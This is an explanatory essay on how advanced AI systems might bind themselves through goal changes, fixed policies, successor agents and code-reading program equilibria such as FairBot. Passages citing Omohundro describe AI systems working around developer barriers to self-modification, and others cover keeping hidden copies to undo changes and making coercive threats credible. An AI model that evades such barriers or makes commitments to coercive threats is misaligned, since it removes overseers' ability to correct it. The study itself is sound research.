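# How advanced AI systems could bind themselves through self-modification, commitment devices and computer-mediated contracts

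## What it means to commit, and why AI systems might do it differently

A commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future choices. For example, a buyer leaves a deposit, a government signs a treaty, or a general burns the bridge behind his army. Each gives up a course of action, usually to change what somebody else will do. A commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe the agent will keep it. Whatever makes it hold (the deposit, the treaty's penalties, the missing bridge) is a commitment device. Economists and strategists have studied commitment since the 1950s, mostly in wage talks, trade and nuclear deterrence.

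A newer question is whether advanced AI systems could bind themselves in ways that people and states cannot, and whether that would make their dealings with one another safer. The discussion centres on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses the term broadly, to cover both single systems that act like agents and people who work with powerful but narrow tools. The worry is cooperation failure, an outcome such as war, a carried-out threat or mutual defection that is worse for all parties than another they could have reached. Commitment matters because two sides can often see a settlement they both prefer to fighting but fail to reach it, since neither can trust the other to honour it. The political scientist James Fearon listed this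 problem among the main reasons rational states go to war.

### Three games

Game theory describes such situations by the strategies open to each player and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and Player 1's payoff stands first:

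| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1: D** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player who defects gets 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore one point better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer the −1 they would each get from mutual cooperation. Clifton distinguishes "greed", which is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, from "fear", which is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, both equal 1. The usual example is an arms race, in which both states would prefer that neither arm, but neither wants to disarm alone.

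In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. To cooperate is to swerve, and to defect is to drive on:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: D** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Greed is still 1, but a player who expects the other to drive on now does better by swerving, since swerving yields −1 and a crash yields −10. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each drives on with probability one tenth. Swerving and driving on then both yield −0.1 on average, so neither driver can do better by changing strategy, and one encounter in a hundred ends in a crash. The drivers also crash if each drives on in the hope of reaching the equilibrium he prefers.

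The last game has a Threatener, who demands something such as a share of resources, and a Target, whose payoff stands first:

| | Threatener: threaten | Threatener: do not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Target: give in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target: refuse** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Carrying out a threat hurts both sides. In one equilibrium, the Threatener threatens and the Target gives in. In another, the Target is prepared to refuse, so the Threatener makes no threat. The players' expectations determine which equilibrium they reach. With these payoffs, the Threatener gains on average from threatening only if the Target gives in more than two times in seven. If the Threatener expects the first equilibrium and the Target expects the second, the Threatener threatens, the Target refuses, and their payoffs are −10 and −2.

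Clifton adds in a note that this matrix oversimplifies because it assumes the threat is credible. In the matrix, refusal leads automatically to punishment, but in reality the Threatener would still have to decide whether to carry out the threat.

### Why bare threats and promises fail

The threat game can also be played as a sequence of moves. The Threatener makes a demand, and the Target gives in or refuses. If the Target refuses, the Threatener either carries out the threat or drops it. The matrix has no entry for a dropped threat, so we assume both players then get 0.

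We can solve such a game by working backward from the last move. After a refusal, the Threatener gets −2 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it. Carrying it out can no longer change the Target's mind, so the Threatener drops the threat. The Target can predict this, so it expects 0 from refusing and −5 from giving in, and it refuses. The Threatener can predict the refusal, so it has nothing to gain from making the threat.

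Game theorists call the result of this reasoning a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and of every subgame, meaning whatever remains to be played from a given point on. Suppose the Threatener's strategy is to threaten and to punish a refusal, and the Target's is to give in. This is a Nash equilibrium because the Threatener never has to carry out the punishment, but it isn't subgame perfect because the Threatener would do better not to punish if the Target did refuse.

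Promises fail for the same reason. Suppose the players of the Prisoner's Dilemma move in turn, and Player 2 promises to cooperate if Player 1 does. Once Player 1 has cooperated, Player 2 gets −1 for keeping the promise and 0 for breaking it, so Player 2 breaks it. Player 1 expects this and defects, because cooperating would yield −3. Both end up with −2. The reasoning that protects a Target from bluffs therefore also prevents a deal that both players wanted.

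People do not reliably behave this way. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Backward reasoning implies that the responder should accept any positive amount, yet experimental subjects typically reject unfair splits, which Clifton regards as equivalent to carrying out a costly threat. Repeated dealings also change the calculation, because an agent that does what it said it would do will be believed more readily later. Clifton mentions that AI systems trained among many other agents could also develop humanlike habits in games. Subgame perfection is best treated as a benchmark for one-off dealings between calculating agents, and how closely any particular AI system would match it is an empirical question.

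### Giving up options

Now suppose that, before making its demand, the Threatener makes itself unable to drop the threat, and the Target knows this. The Target must then choose between −5 and −10, so it gives in. The Threatener gets 5, whereas it would have got nothing if it could still back down. Commitment also helps in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. If Player 2 can no longer defect after Player 1 cooperates, Player 1 gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so it cooperates, and both players do better than they would have without the commitment.

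The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) called it a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it at work.

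His central example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't convince the seller, since any buyer would say it. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable, publicly recorded bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the bet, which leaves the seller to choose between accepting $16,000 and keeping the house.

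Schelling found the same manoeuvre in ordinary negotiations. Union officials who want $2 an hour but expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until any official who settled for less than $2 would lose his post. This reduces the officials' own authority, so management faces a strike that they could not call off even if they wanted to. Some devices protect people from threats. A time lock on a bank vault makes it pointless to threaten the manager, and a police officer who writes the licence number on an unerasable, numbered ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer be talked out of issuing it.

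Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, describes the same pattern in war, where an army burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who expects the army to retreat may keep advancing, but if it has no way to retreat, he has to decide what to do against troops that can only fight. Xenophon placed his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine for this reason, and when he had to attack a hill himself, he left its defenders a way out. The side that commits gains an advantage by leaving the other side what Schelling, borrowing a legal term, calls the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, along with the burden of using it.

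### What the effect of a commitment depends on

Whether these examples work depends mostly on four properties of the commitment: whether it can be undone, whether others can see it, whether it is conditional, and when the agent makes it.

A seller can get the house buyer's bet undone. The third party collects only if the price goes above $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten, if he declines, to sell at $16,000, which would leave him with nothing. Schelling notes that bets with many different people would be harder to undo, since bringing them all into the negotiation costs money. Threats can also be undone. Once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like to cancel it, so any loophole that the Target can spot in advance makes the threat less believable. But complete irrevocability is also risky. If the union has misjudged and the management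 cannot afford $2, there will be a strike that neither side wanted and neither can stop.

It also matters who can cancel a commitment. A threat is useless if its target can release the Threatener from it, so the Threatener has to make the commitment to a third party or a machine. A promise is a commitment to the partner in the bargain. Schelling's example is a corporation's "right" to be sued. A company couldn't borrow or sign contracts without this right, even though it sounds like a burden.

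A commitment that nobody else can see binds its owner without influencing anyone. In Chicken, the traditional winning move is to throw the steering wheel out of the window, but Clifton observes that a driver has less reason to do this if the other driver cannot see it. Greater transparency can therefore encourage dangerous commitments, but Clifton points out that it can also prevent them, since a country that watches its rival closely is likely to notice work on a doomsday device. He leaves open when each effect dominates. Others must also be able to see whether a commitment has been carried out. For example, a voter in a secret ballot cannot sell his vote because he cannot prove how he voted. This is a disadvantage if he wants the money, but it protects him if somebody is trying to coerce him.

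Some games call for unconditional commitments and others for conditional ones. In Chicken an unconditional commitment is enough, because a driver who has visibly lost the ability to swerve leaves the other a choice between −1 and −10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits unconditionally to cooperate, the other defects and the committed player gets −3. A conditional commitment works better there. Its content depends on what another party does or has committed to, as in "I will cooperate if you do". Threats are also conditional, since a Threatener bound to do the damage whatever happened would give the Target no reason to pay. In some games a player has to commit to both a threat if the other player makes one move and a promise if he makes the other, each the opposite of what the player would do if free. Conditions have to be checkable, so Schelling advises attaching threats to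 visible deeds rather than intentions.

Whoever commits first gets the better equilibrium, provided the other side finds out in time. In the threat game, the Target can also bind itself. If it visibly commits to refuse before any threat arrives, the Threatener can expect −2 from making a threat and 0 from staying quiet, so it stays quiet. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding and people bargain by post. A letter binds its writer at signing, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. A buyer and seller may therefore each sign a final offer while the other's is still in the mail, making a sale impossible. With the payoffs above, crossed commitments bring −10 to each driver in Chicken, and −10 to the Target and −2 to the Threatener in the threat game. Clifton sees the same danger for AI systems and calls it commitment races.

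The "cross my heart" society was a thought experiment. In a footnote, Schelling called it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. They can try many methods, but most are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available, so the study of human commitment is largely about who happens to be able to commit, and how.

### What might differ for AI systems

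Most later work takes up the idea that AI could change this in the form Clifton gave it in his agenda of January 2020. He wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches the worst-case risks of advanced AI and where he was executive director until January 2025. It is no longer the organisation's programme, but the organisation's *Research Overview* describes it as still influential, above all on its work on safe Pareto improvements (changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were).

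Clifton names three abilities that may set machine intelligence apart in dealings between powerful actors: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or creating successor agents, and modelling other agents. In his section on credibility, he writes that transformative AI systems may be relatively transparent to one another and may be able to rewrite themselves or construct sophisticated commitment devices. They may also enter "computer-mediated contracts", the economist Hal Varian's term for agreements whose terms a computer observes, checks or carries out.

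These abilities would matter because they might overcome some of the limits on human commitments. An agent that has changed its own goals may find the change harder to undo than a politician finds a public pledge. Code that others can read might show a commitment more plainly than a speech does, and a program can specify the conditions exactly. All of this is conjecture about systems that did not exist when Clifton wrote. Clifton introduces the idea with "It is possible that" and puts no probability or date on any of it. The passage leads into the research question of how plausible changes in the ability to commit would affect the risk of cooperation failure.

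He also asks how AI might make credibility harder to achieve. Humans have evolved signals, such as visible anger, that show others when they mean what they say, and AI systems lack them. A system whose workings nobody can interpret may also have trouble convincing others that it will keep a commitment. Clifton wonders whether systems that grow more opaque over time will have a motive to commit early, while their overseers still understand them well enough to believe the commitment. It is also unclear whether the game-theoretic reasoning above would describe AI systems. Those with humans in the loop, or with decision rules produced by an evolutionary training process, may follow a mix of heuristics that no utility function captures.

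Even if AI systems gain these abilities, their value depends on how they are used. Enforceable contracts seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade, but the law enforces only some commitments. For example, it will hold a merchant to a delivery date, while it typically gives an extortionist no way to arrange his own imprisonment if he fails to carry out a threat. A commitment device that an AI system built for itself could enforce threats as well as promises. The agenda acknowledges that a better technical understanding of commitment could make coercive threats more frequent and more effective, and it leaves open how different society would be if anyone could commit to anything.

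## Changing oneself in order to be bound

Most of Schelling's commitment devices, like the buyer's bet or the bank's time lock, are external to the person who uses them. An AI system might instead change how it makes decisions. People can do this only slowly and clumsily, by forming habits or taking vows. A program with access to its own code could in principle do it in one step. It could also write another program to act in its place.

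### Four kinds of self-binding

Discussions of this idea often run together four acts that give up different things and come undone in different ways.

The most drastic way for an agent to bind itself is to change its goals. Theorists usually represent goals by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the courses of events the agent prefers. An agent that expected blackmail could give itself an enormous dislike of paying blackmailers. It would then no longer judge its actions by its old goals, and the new dislike would also affect its choices in cases it had not foreseen, such as a trivial demand backed by a terrible threat. The agent would have little reason to reverse the change, because it would judge the reversal by its new goals. Someone else, such as a developer restoring an earlier version, would usually have to undo it.

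An agent can also keep its goals but commit to a fixed policy, the rule that selects its next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. A Threatener might write "if the Target refuses, carry out the threat" into its code, giving up the freedom to decide how to respond when the time comes. But it still prefers to drop a refused threat, so once the Target refuses, it has a reason to delete the instruction, and it needs only access to its own code to do so.

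The two acts can produce identical behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that for any policy, one can write a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. An agent with that function will follow the policy because it wants to. The difference shows only when the agent gets a chance to reconsider.

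A third option is to build a successor, a new agent that acts in place of the old one. The builder gives up direct control and may never regain it if the successor is more capable. The builder could still undo the commitment while it is able to shut the successor down. The commitment also fails if the successor turns out to have goals its builder did not intend.

Finally, an agent can hand a single matter, such as one negotiation, to a subagent with fixed instructions. In a recent agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives subagents "bound to auditable instructions" as an example of how AI systems might make credible commitments. The agent gives up the least control this way, since it still decides everything else. But the arrangement is easy to undo if the agent can recall the subagent or ignore its agreements. Fixed instructions therefore bind the agent only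 if it has also handed over the money or powers needed to carry them out.

### The threat game when the players can change themselves

In the threat game, a Threatener that meets a refusal gets −2 by carrying out its threat and 0 by dropping it. If it wants to make the threat believable by changing its goals, it has to reverse that ranking, and how it does so matters. Suppose it gives itself a taste for punishment worth 3. Carrying out the threat would then yield 1, which is better than the 0 from dropping it, but the Threatener would also gain by threatening a Target that is certain to refuse, so it would seek out refusals.

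A dislike of backing down, also worth 3, works better. Dropping a refused threat now yields −3, so the Threatener prefers to carry it out for −2. It still won't threaten a Target it knows will refuse, because making no threat yields 0. The Target can protect itself with a similar change. Giving in normally yields −5 for the Target and refusing yields −10, so it will refuse if it has a dislike of giving in worth 6, which lowers the payoff from giving in to −11.

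The table shows how the game goes when the players bind themselves in different orders, with payoffs measured by their original goals.

| Who binds itself | What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener first, to punish refusal, and the Target sees it | The Target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| Target first, to refuse, and the Threatener sees it | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both, neither seeing the other do it | Threat, refusal, punishment | −10 | −2 |

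In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) works through the same situations with people who can change their dispositions. He imagines two self-interested people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive. One turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out every threat he makes even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other man his slave by threatening to set it off. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave then turns himself into a "threat-ignorer", which ends his slavery.

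The threat-fulfiller bound himself first, but only to carry out the threats he made. He was still free to decide which threats to make, and he had no reason to make one that he knew would fail. Parfit remarks that the threat-fulfiller had "foolishly" not threatened to ignore such a change in his slave. If he had also bound himself to go on making threats however the slave changed, the slave would have gained nothing by changing. Moving first therefore secures the Threatener's 5 only if the commitment covers making the threat as well as carrying it out.

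Parfit's story ends with the outcome in the table's last row. The threat-fulfiller briefly forgets that the other man has changed, demands a coconut, and blows them both up when the other man refuses. AI systems could reach the same outcome through slow verification rather than forgetting. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done.

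### The robber and the toxin

Two philosophical puzzles help show what self-binding requires. Parfit took the first from Schelling and returned to it in Parfit (2001), *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now pointless and that the man cannot call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone.

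The drug leaves the man's goals intact but breaks the connection between his goals and his actions, which the threat relied on. In Parfit's description, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He cannot restore the connection at will, but it returns when the drug wears off.

Parfit used the case against David Gauthier, who argued that it is rational to act on a disposition if having it is in our interests. Gauthier replied that the man's crazy acts do him good because they convince the robber. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy acts now have only bad effects. On Gauthier's view, they are still rational because they come from a useful disposition, which Parfit finds hard to believe. He concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational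 to act on it.

If Gauthier is right, a rational agent that has promised to cooperate can keep its word. If Parfit is right, an agent that judges each act on its merits will want to drop its disposition to cooperate when the time comes to act on it, and will keep the commitment only if it cannot drop the disposition. The revised drug case favours Parfit, although a designer could build an AI system that follows either view.

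Gregory Kavka posed the second puzzle in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and the money arrives in the morning whether or not you later drink. You may not use side bets, hired enforcers or hypnosis. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

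Defenders of the Rationalist Solution hold that you can rationally form the intention to drink and then drink. *On the Rationalist Solution* explains that they would have to show more than some reason to drink, since better reasons for refraining may override it. The reason for drinking must be the stronger one, all things considered. Gauthier raised a similar difficulty about nuclear deterrence, claiming that people who thought retaliation irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. Parfit answers that they could sometimes acquire the disposition to retaliate indirectly, through drugs or hypnosis.

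Kavka's rules forbid such methods, which separates intending to drink from being bound to drink. Someone who could install an unbreakable rule to drink would collect the million and be ill for a day, and there would be no paradox. A self-modifying AI system might have that option. But if it could delete the rule one minute after midnight, anyone who knew this would have as much reason to doubt the system as to doubt a person.

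### Would an agent change its own goals?

The standard view is that an AI system would not change its own goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk that AI systems will protect their utility functions, because an agent with different goals would do less to advance the current ones. He allows three exceptions in the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Two are obscure cases, in which the utility function refers to its own stored value or is so large that deleting parts of it saves useful space. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict might add a taste for costly retribution to its goals and reveal this to its opponent as a deterrent.

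Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, still calls such situations "rare and artificial", but adds cases in which others press an agent to change. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might agree to altered goals that keep some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. The second case bears directly on war, because a loser that cannot credibly promise to stay peaceful might be able to accept a change that makes it peaceful.

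Everitt and colleagues formalized the basic argument. In their model, each action also selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent values a future at u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where the discount factor γ also lies between 0 and 1. Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it reset its own utility function to a constant 1.

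The agent's choice depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the goals it will have then. After the reset, every step scores 1 whatever happens on the board, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, so resetting is optimal. An "ignorant" agent uses its present goals but predicts its future as though its present policy would keep choosing its actions. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present goals and also foresees how its modified self would act. It doesn't use the bug, because a self that always scores 1 would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that, whatever a realistic agent observes, any policy it adopts will serve its original goals as well as its original policy would have.

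This improves on an earlier result in Hibbard (2011), *Model-based Utility Functions*, which assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. But the newer proof assumes that what the agent observes cannot depend on its self-modifications. This matters a great deal here, since in the threat game the Target gives in because it has seen the Threatener change. If nobody can react to the change, a Threatener that modifies itself to punish gains nothing and loses 2 whenever the Target refuses, so the theorem correctly implies that it will not modify itself. Without the assumption, the same realistic agent expects 5 from a visible change and 0 from staying as it is, so its present goals favor changing them. Everitt and colleagues do not prove this, but it follows from the payoffs and fits Omohundro's third exception.

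Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that a general AI system might have a standing motive to alter its goals so that it can bargain, promise, threaten and resist blackmail better. This would require others to be able to observe at least part of its utility function. They add that in highly competitive environments, such systems might converge on nearly the same goals. Their disagreement with Omohundro is largely about circumstances. A chess robot playing alone has little use for visibly changing its goals, whereas a system that constantly negotiates with others who can inspect it might do so often. Neither side offers measurements of how common such changes would be.

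In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI system would have the same reasons as humans to fear a more capable AI system, including its own successor. He uses "fear" as a metaphor for how a system pursuing goals would act. Copying its goal into the successor may not help. For example, if the goal is to maximise the paper clips that "I" make, "I" in the copy refers to the successor, so the two systems would compete for steel.

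Sharing a single training objective may also fail, because systems often learn goals that only correlated with the objective during training. Salib describes an AI system trained to open chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, a system that had learned to value bending metal into clips might train a successor that valued casting them.

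Salib expects AI systems to become able first to recognise this danger, then to improve themselves, and only later to reliably give a successor their own goals. He therefore predicts that AI ability will plateau at roughly human level, at least if the choice is left to the AI systems. His evidence about AI abilities came from GPT-4 and is now old. The argument also applies mainly to successors more capable than their makers. A simple subagent that follows written instructions poses much less of this danger, so building one is the safer way for an agent to bind itself.

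### Who can undo the change?

An agent that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its commitments. Omohundro's talk considers developers who want to stop a system from modifying itself. They might block access to its machine code, or give it a revulsion to changing its source code. He expects a capable system to treat either barrier as a problem to solve. It could build proxy agents to run the modified computations, or add a layer of software that it can change while leaving its original code alone. A system that set up such a barrier to bind itself could get around it in the same ways.

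Whether an agent would want to undo a change to itself depends on what it changed. Suppose the Threatener has a dislike of backing down worth 3, and the Target has just refused. The Threatener could delete the dislike and drop the threat. A realistic agent judges this option by the goals it has now, scores it at −3, and instead carries out the threat, which it scores at −2. A hedonistic agent judges the option by the goals it would have afterwards, scores it at 0, and deletes the dislike. Changing its goals therefore binds an agent only if it judges the future by its present goals. A fixed policy does not bind even a realistic agent that can still edit the policy, because the agent's unchanged goals rank dropping the threat above carrying it out.

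A change of goals can also be reversible. Omohundro expects AI systems to keep redundant copies of their data and to create agents that promote their goals. Before changing its goals, an agent would have a motive to leave behind a copy with instructions to restore the old ones once the other side had given in. Proving to another system that no such copy exists is a separate problem from making the change. Parfit saw a similar problem in humans. It is often best for people to appear trustworthy while remaining self-interested, and the case for really changing depends on their being unable to deceive others.

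An agent that wants to be bound must therefore destroy its ability to reverse the change or place that ability elsewhere. Destroying it is risky, because circumstances change. In one version of Parfit's island story, a rescue party has just landed, and the threat-ignorer only has to hand over a coconut to be free. If he cannot lose his disposition to ignore threats, he dies for nothing. A commitment that expires, like the madness of the robber's victim, avoids some of this danger.

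When someone else controls whether an AI system can change itself, the system depends on them. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no one could give approval, and the system could not adopt even a harmless added goal meant to draw threats away from what it values. The organisation suggests an exception for that one change when the system cannot consult humans. But exceptions can be exploited. If an AI system demands 60% but promises to withdraw the demand if the other side has made an incompatible commitment, the other side has a reason to make one.

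### Building a successor together

Two AI systems could build a single successor with a compromise goal, so that neither has to rely on the other's private changes to itself. They would agree on how much weight to give each system's utility function, build or inspect the new agent together, and transfer their resources to it. Neither could then defect, because neither would have the resources to fight. The successor would not want to favour one side, and if it judged the future by its present goals, it would preserve the compromise.

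The gains could be large. In a model Clifton uses, each side's expected payoff from fighting is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of conflict. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one side wins with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 20. The stronger side expects 40 from fighting and the weaker side 20. If the value each side gets from the successor is proportional to the weight given to that side's goals, both do better than by fighting when the stronger side's weight is between 40% and 80%.

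The two sides still have to choose a point within that range, so joint construction moves the bargaining to an earlier stage without settling it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which one agent demands a 50% share of a successor's values and the other demands 80%, backed by a doomsday device. The demands add up to 130%, so they can't both be met, and the device goes off.

Handing resources over to the successor is also difficult. If one system transfers its resources first, the other can keep its own, which recreates the Prisoner's Dilemma that the successor was supposed to end. Transferring in small steps would limit what either side could lose at once. Each system would also have to check that the other had not hidden a bias in the new agent. Salib's argument about learned goals suggests that a trained successor might also pursue something neither system intended.

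### What current systems can do

The theory mostly assumes agents with explicit goals that they can inspect and edit. As Salib notes, machine learning spreads whatever goals a system acquires across billions of parameters, so a language model cannot give itself a dislike of backing down by editing a line of code. Further training might change its dispositions, but the result would be less certain than the theory assumes.

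Delegation is closer to current practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans tests that begin with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations in which language-model agents delegate to subagents. The tests would look for models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or that make high-stakes commitments without first gathering information they had the time and tools to get. Its researchers report that current models help with some conceptual tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns how well models reason about commitments, not whether they could bind themselves.

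## Programs that decide by reading each other's code

A rule that an agent writes into its own code binds the agent only while the agent cannot delete it, and influences others only if they can see it. Game theorists study a setting that meets both requirements by assumption. Each player hands its decision to a program that the player cannot change afterwards and that the other player's program can read. A program can then carry a conditional commitment, such as "cooperate if the other program will cooperate with me". The main difficulty is determining whether this condition holds when the other program contains the same one.

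### The program game

We can build a program game on top of any ordinary game. Suppose two players choose actions a₁ and a₂, and player i gets the payoff uᵢ(a₁, a₂). In the program game, each player chooses a program instead. The program receives the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. The players must choose from a set of programs that always stop and give an answer when they face one another. If Player 1 submits p and Player 2 submits q, Player 1's action is p(q), the output of p after reading q, and Player 2's action is q(p). Player i therefore gets

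Uᵢ(p, q) = uᵢ(p(q), q(p)).

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. It is a pair (p, q) such that U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ that Player 1 could submit, and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′) for every program q′ that Player 2 could submit. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

Some programs ignore the other program's code. DefectBot always defects, and CooperateBot always cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because −2 is the best anyone can get against a program that always defects. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomise is also a program equilibrium. Reading code therefore never removes the bad equilibrium, but it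 can add better ones, because a player who switches programs may now also change what the other program does.

### Cooperating only with a copy

A program that was later named CliqueBot plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by comparing the other program's source code with its own. It cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. A program can contain a description of its own text through a standard programming trick called quining. McAfee and Howard each described the program in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later showed that two copies of it form an equilibrium.

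If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets −1. If Player 2 switches to any other program, Player 1's CliqueBot defects, and Player 2 gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching. CliqueBot is also safe to submit because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate too.

But the equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that the two programs defect against each other if one copy contains an extra comment, which has no effect on what the program does, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Two players who both wanted to cooperate would then get −2 each.

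A designer could give the program a list of other texts to accept. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that someone would then have to do all the reasoning in advance, outside the program, about whom to trust. Copy-matching has the same drawback in a stronger form, because the players have to agree on the exact text before they submit anything. The program then only enforces an agreement they have already reached.

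### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could run the other program to find out, but if both programs did this, neither would ever finish, because each run of one would start a new run of the other.

Barasz and colleagues designed a program, FairBot, that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, rather than running that program to find out. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs once each program is assigned a number.

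Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as the axioms prove only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program cooperates too. A player facing FairBot therefore can't get the 0 for defecting against a cooperator, and the best available payoff is the −1 for mutual cooperation. This means two FairBots are in equilibrium if they cooperate with each other. It isn't obvious that they do, since the condition seems circular: each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does.

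The answer comes from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", the system can also prove S.

This is surprising because we would like to assert that conditional about every statement. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable in general, but only for statements it can prove anyway.

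FairBot's code supplies a conditional of exactly this kind. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and write □X for "X has a proof". Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the first does, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
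3. A proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. The system can prove step 4 by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. The same reasoning does not lead to mutual defection, because FairBot's code does not respond to a proof that its opponent will defect. FairBot defects only when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate.

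The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the apparent infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the argument. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate, and such a proof makes them cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is what Ψ asserts, so we have proved Ψ, and therefore both programs cooperate.

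Critch argues that FairBot could not gain by defecting at the last moment, after proving that the other program will cooperate. Defecting then would seem to raise its owner's payoff from −1 to 0, because the other program's decision no longer depends on FairBot's output. But a program that defected at that point would have different code, and the other FairBot, reading that code, would have found no proof of cooperation. The benefit comes from the code that the other program reads before either program acts, so the player must be unable to swap programs after the reading.

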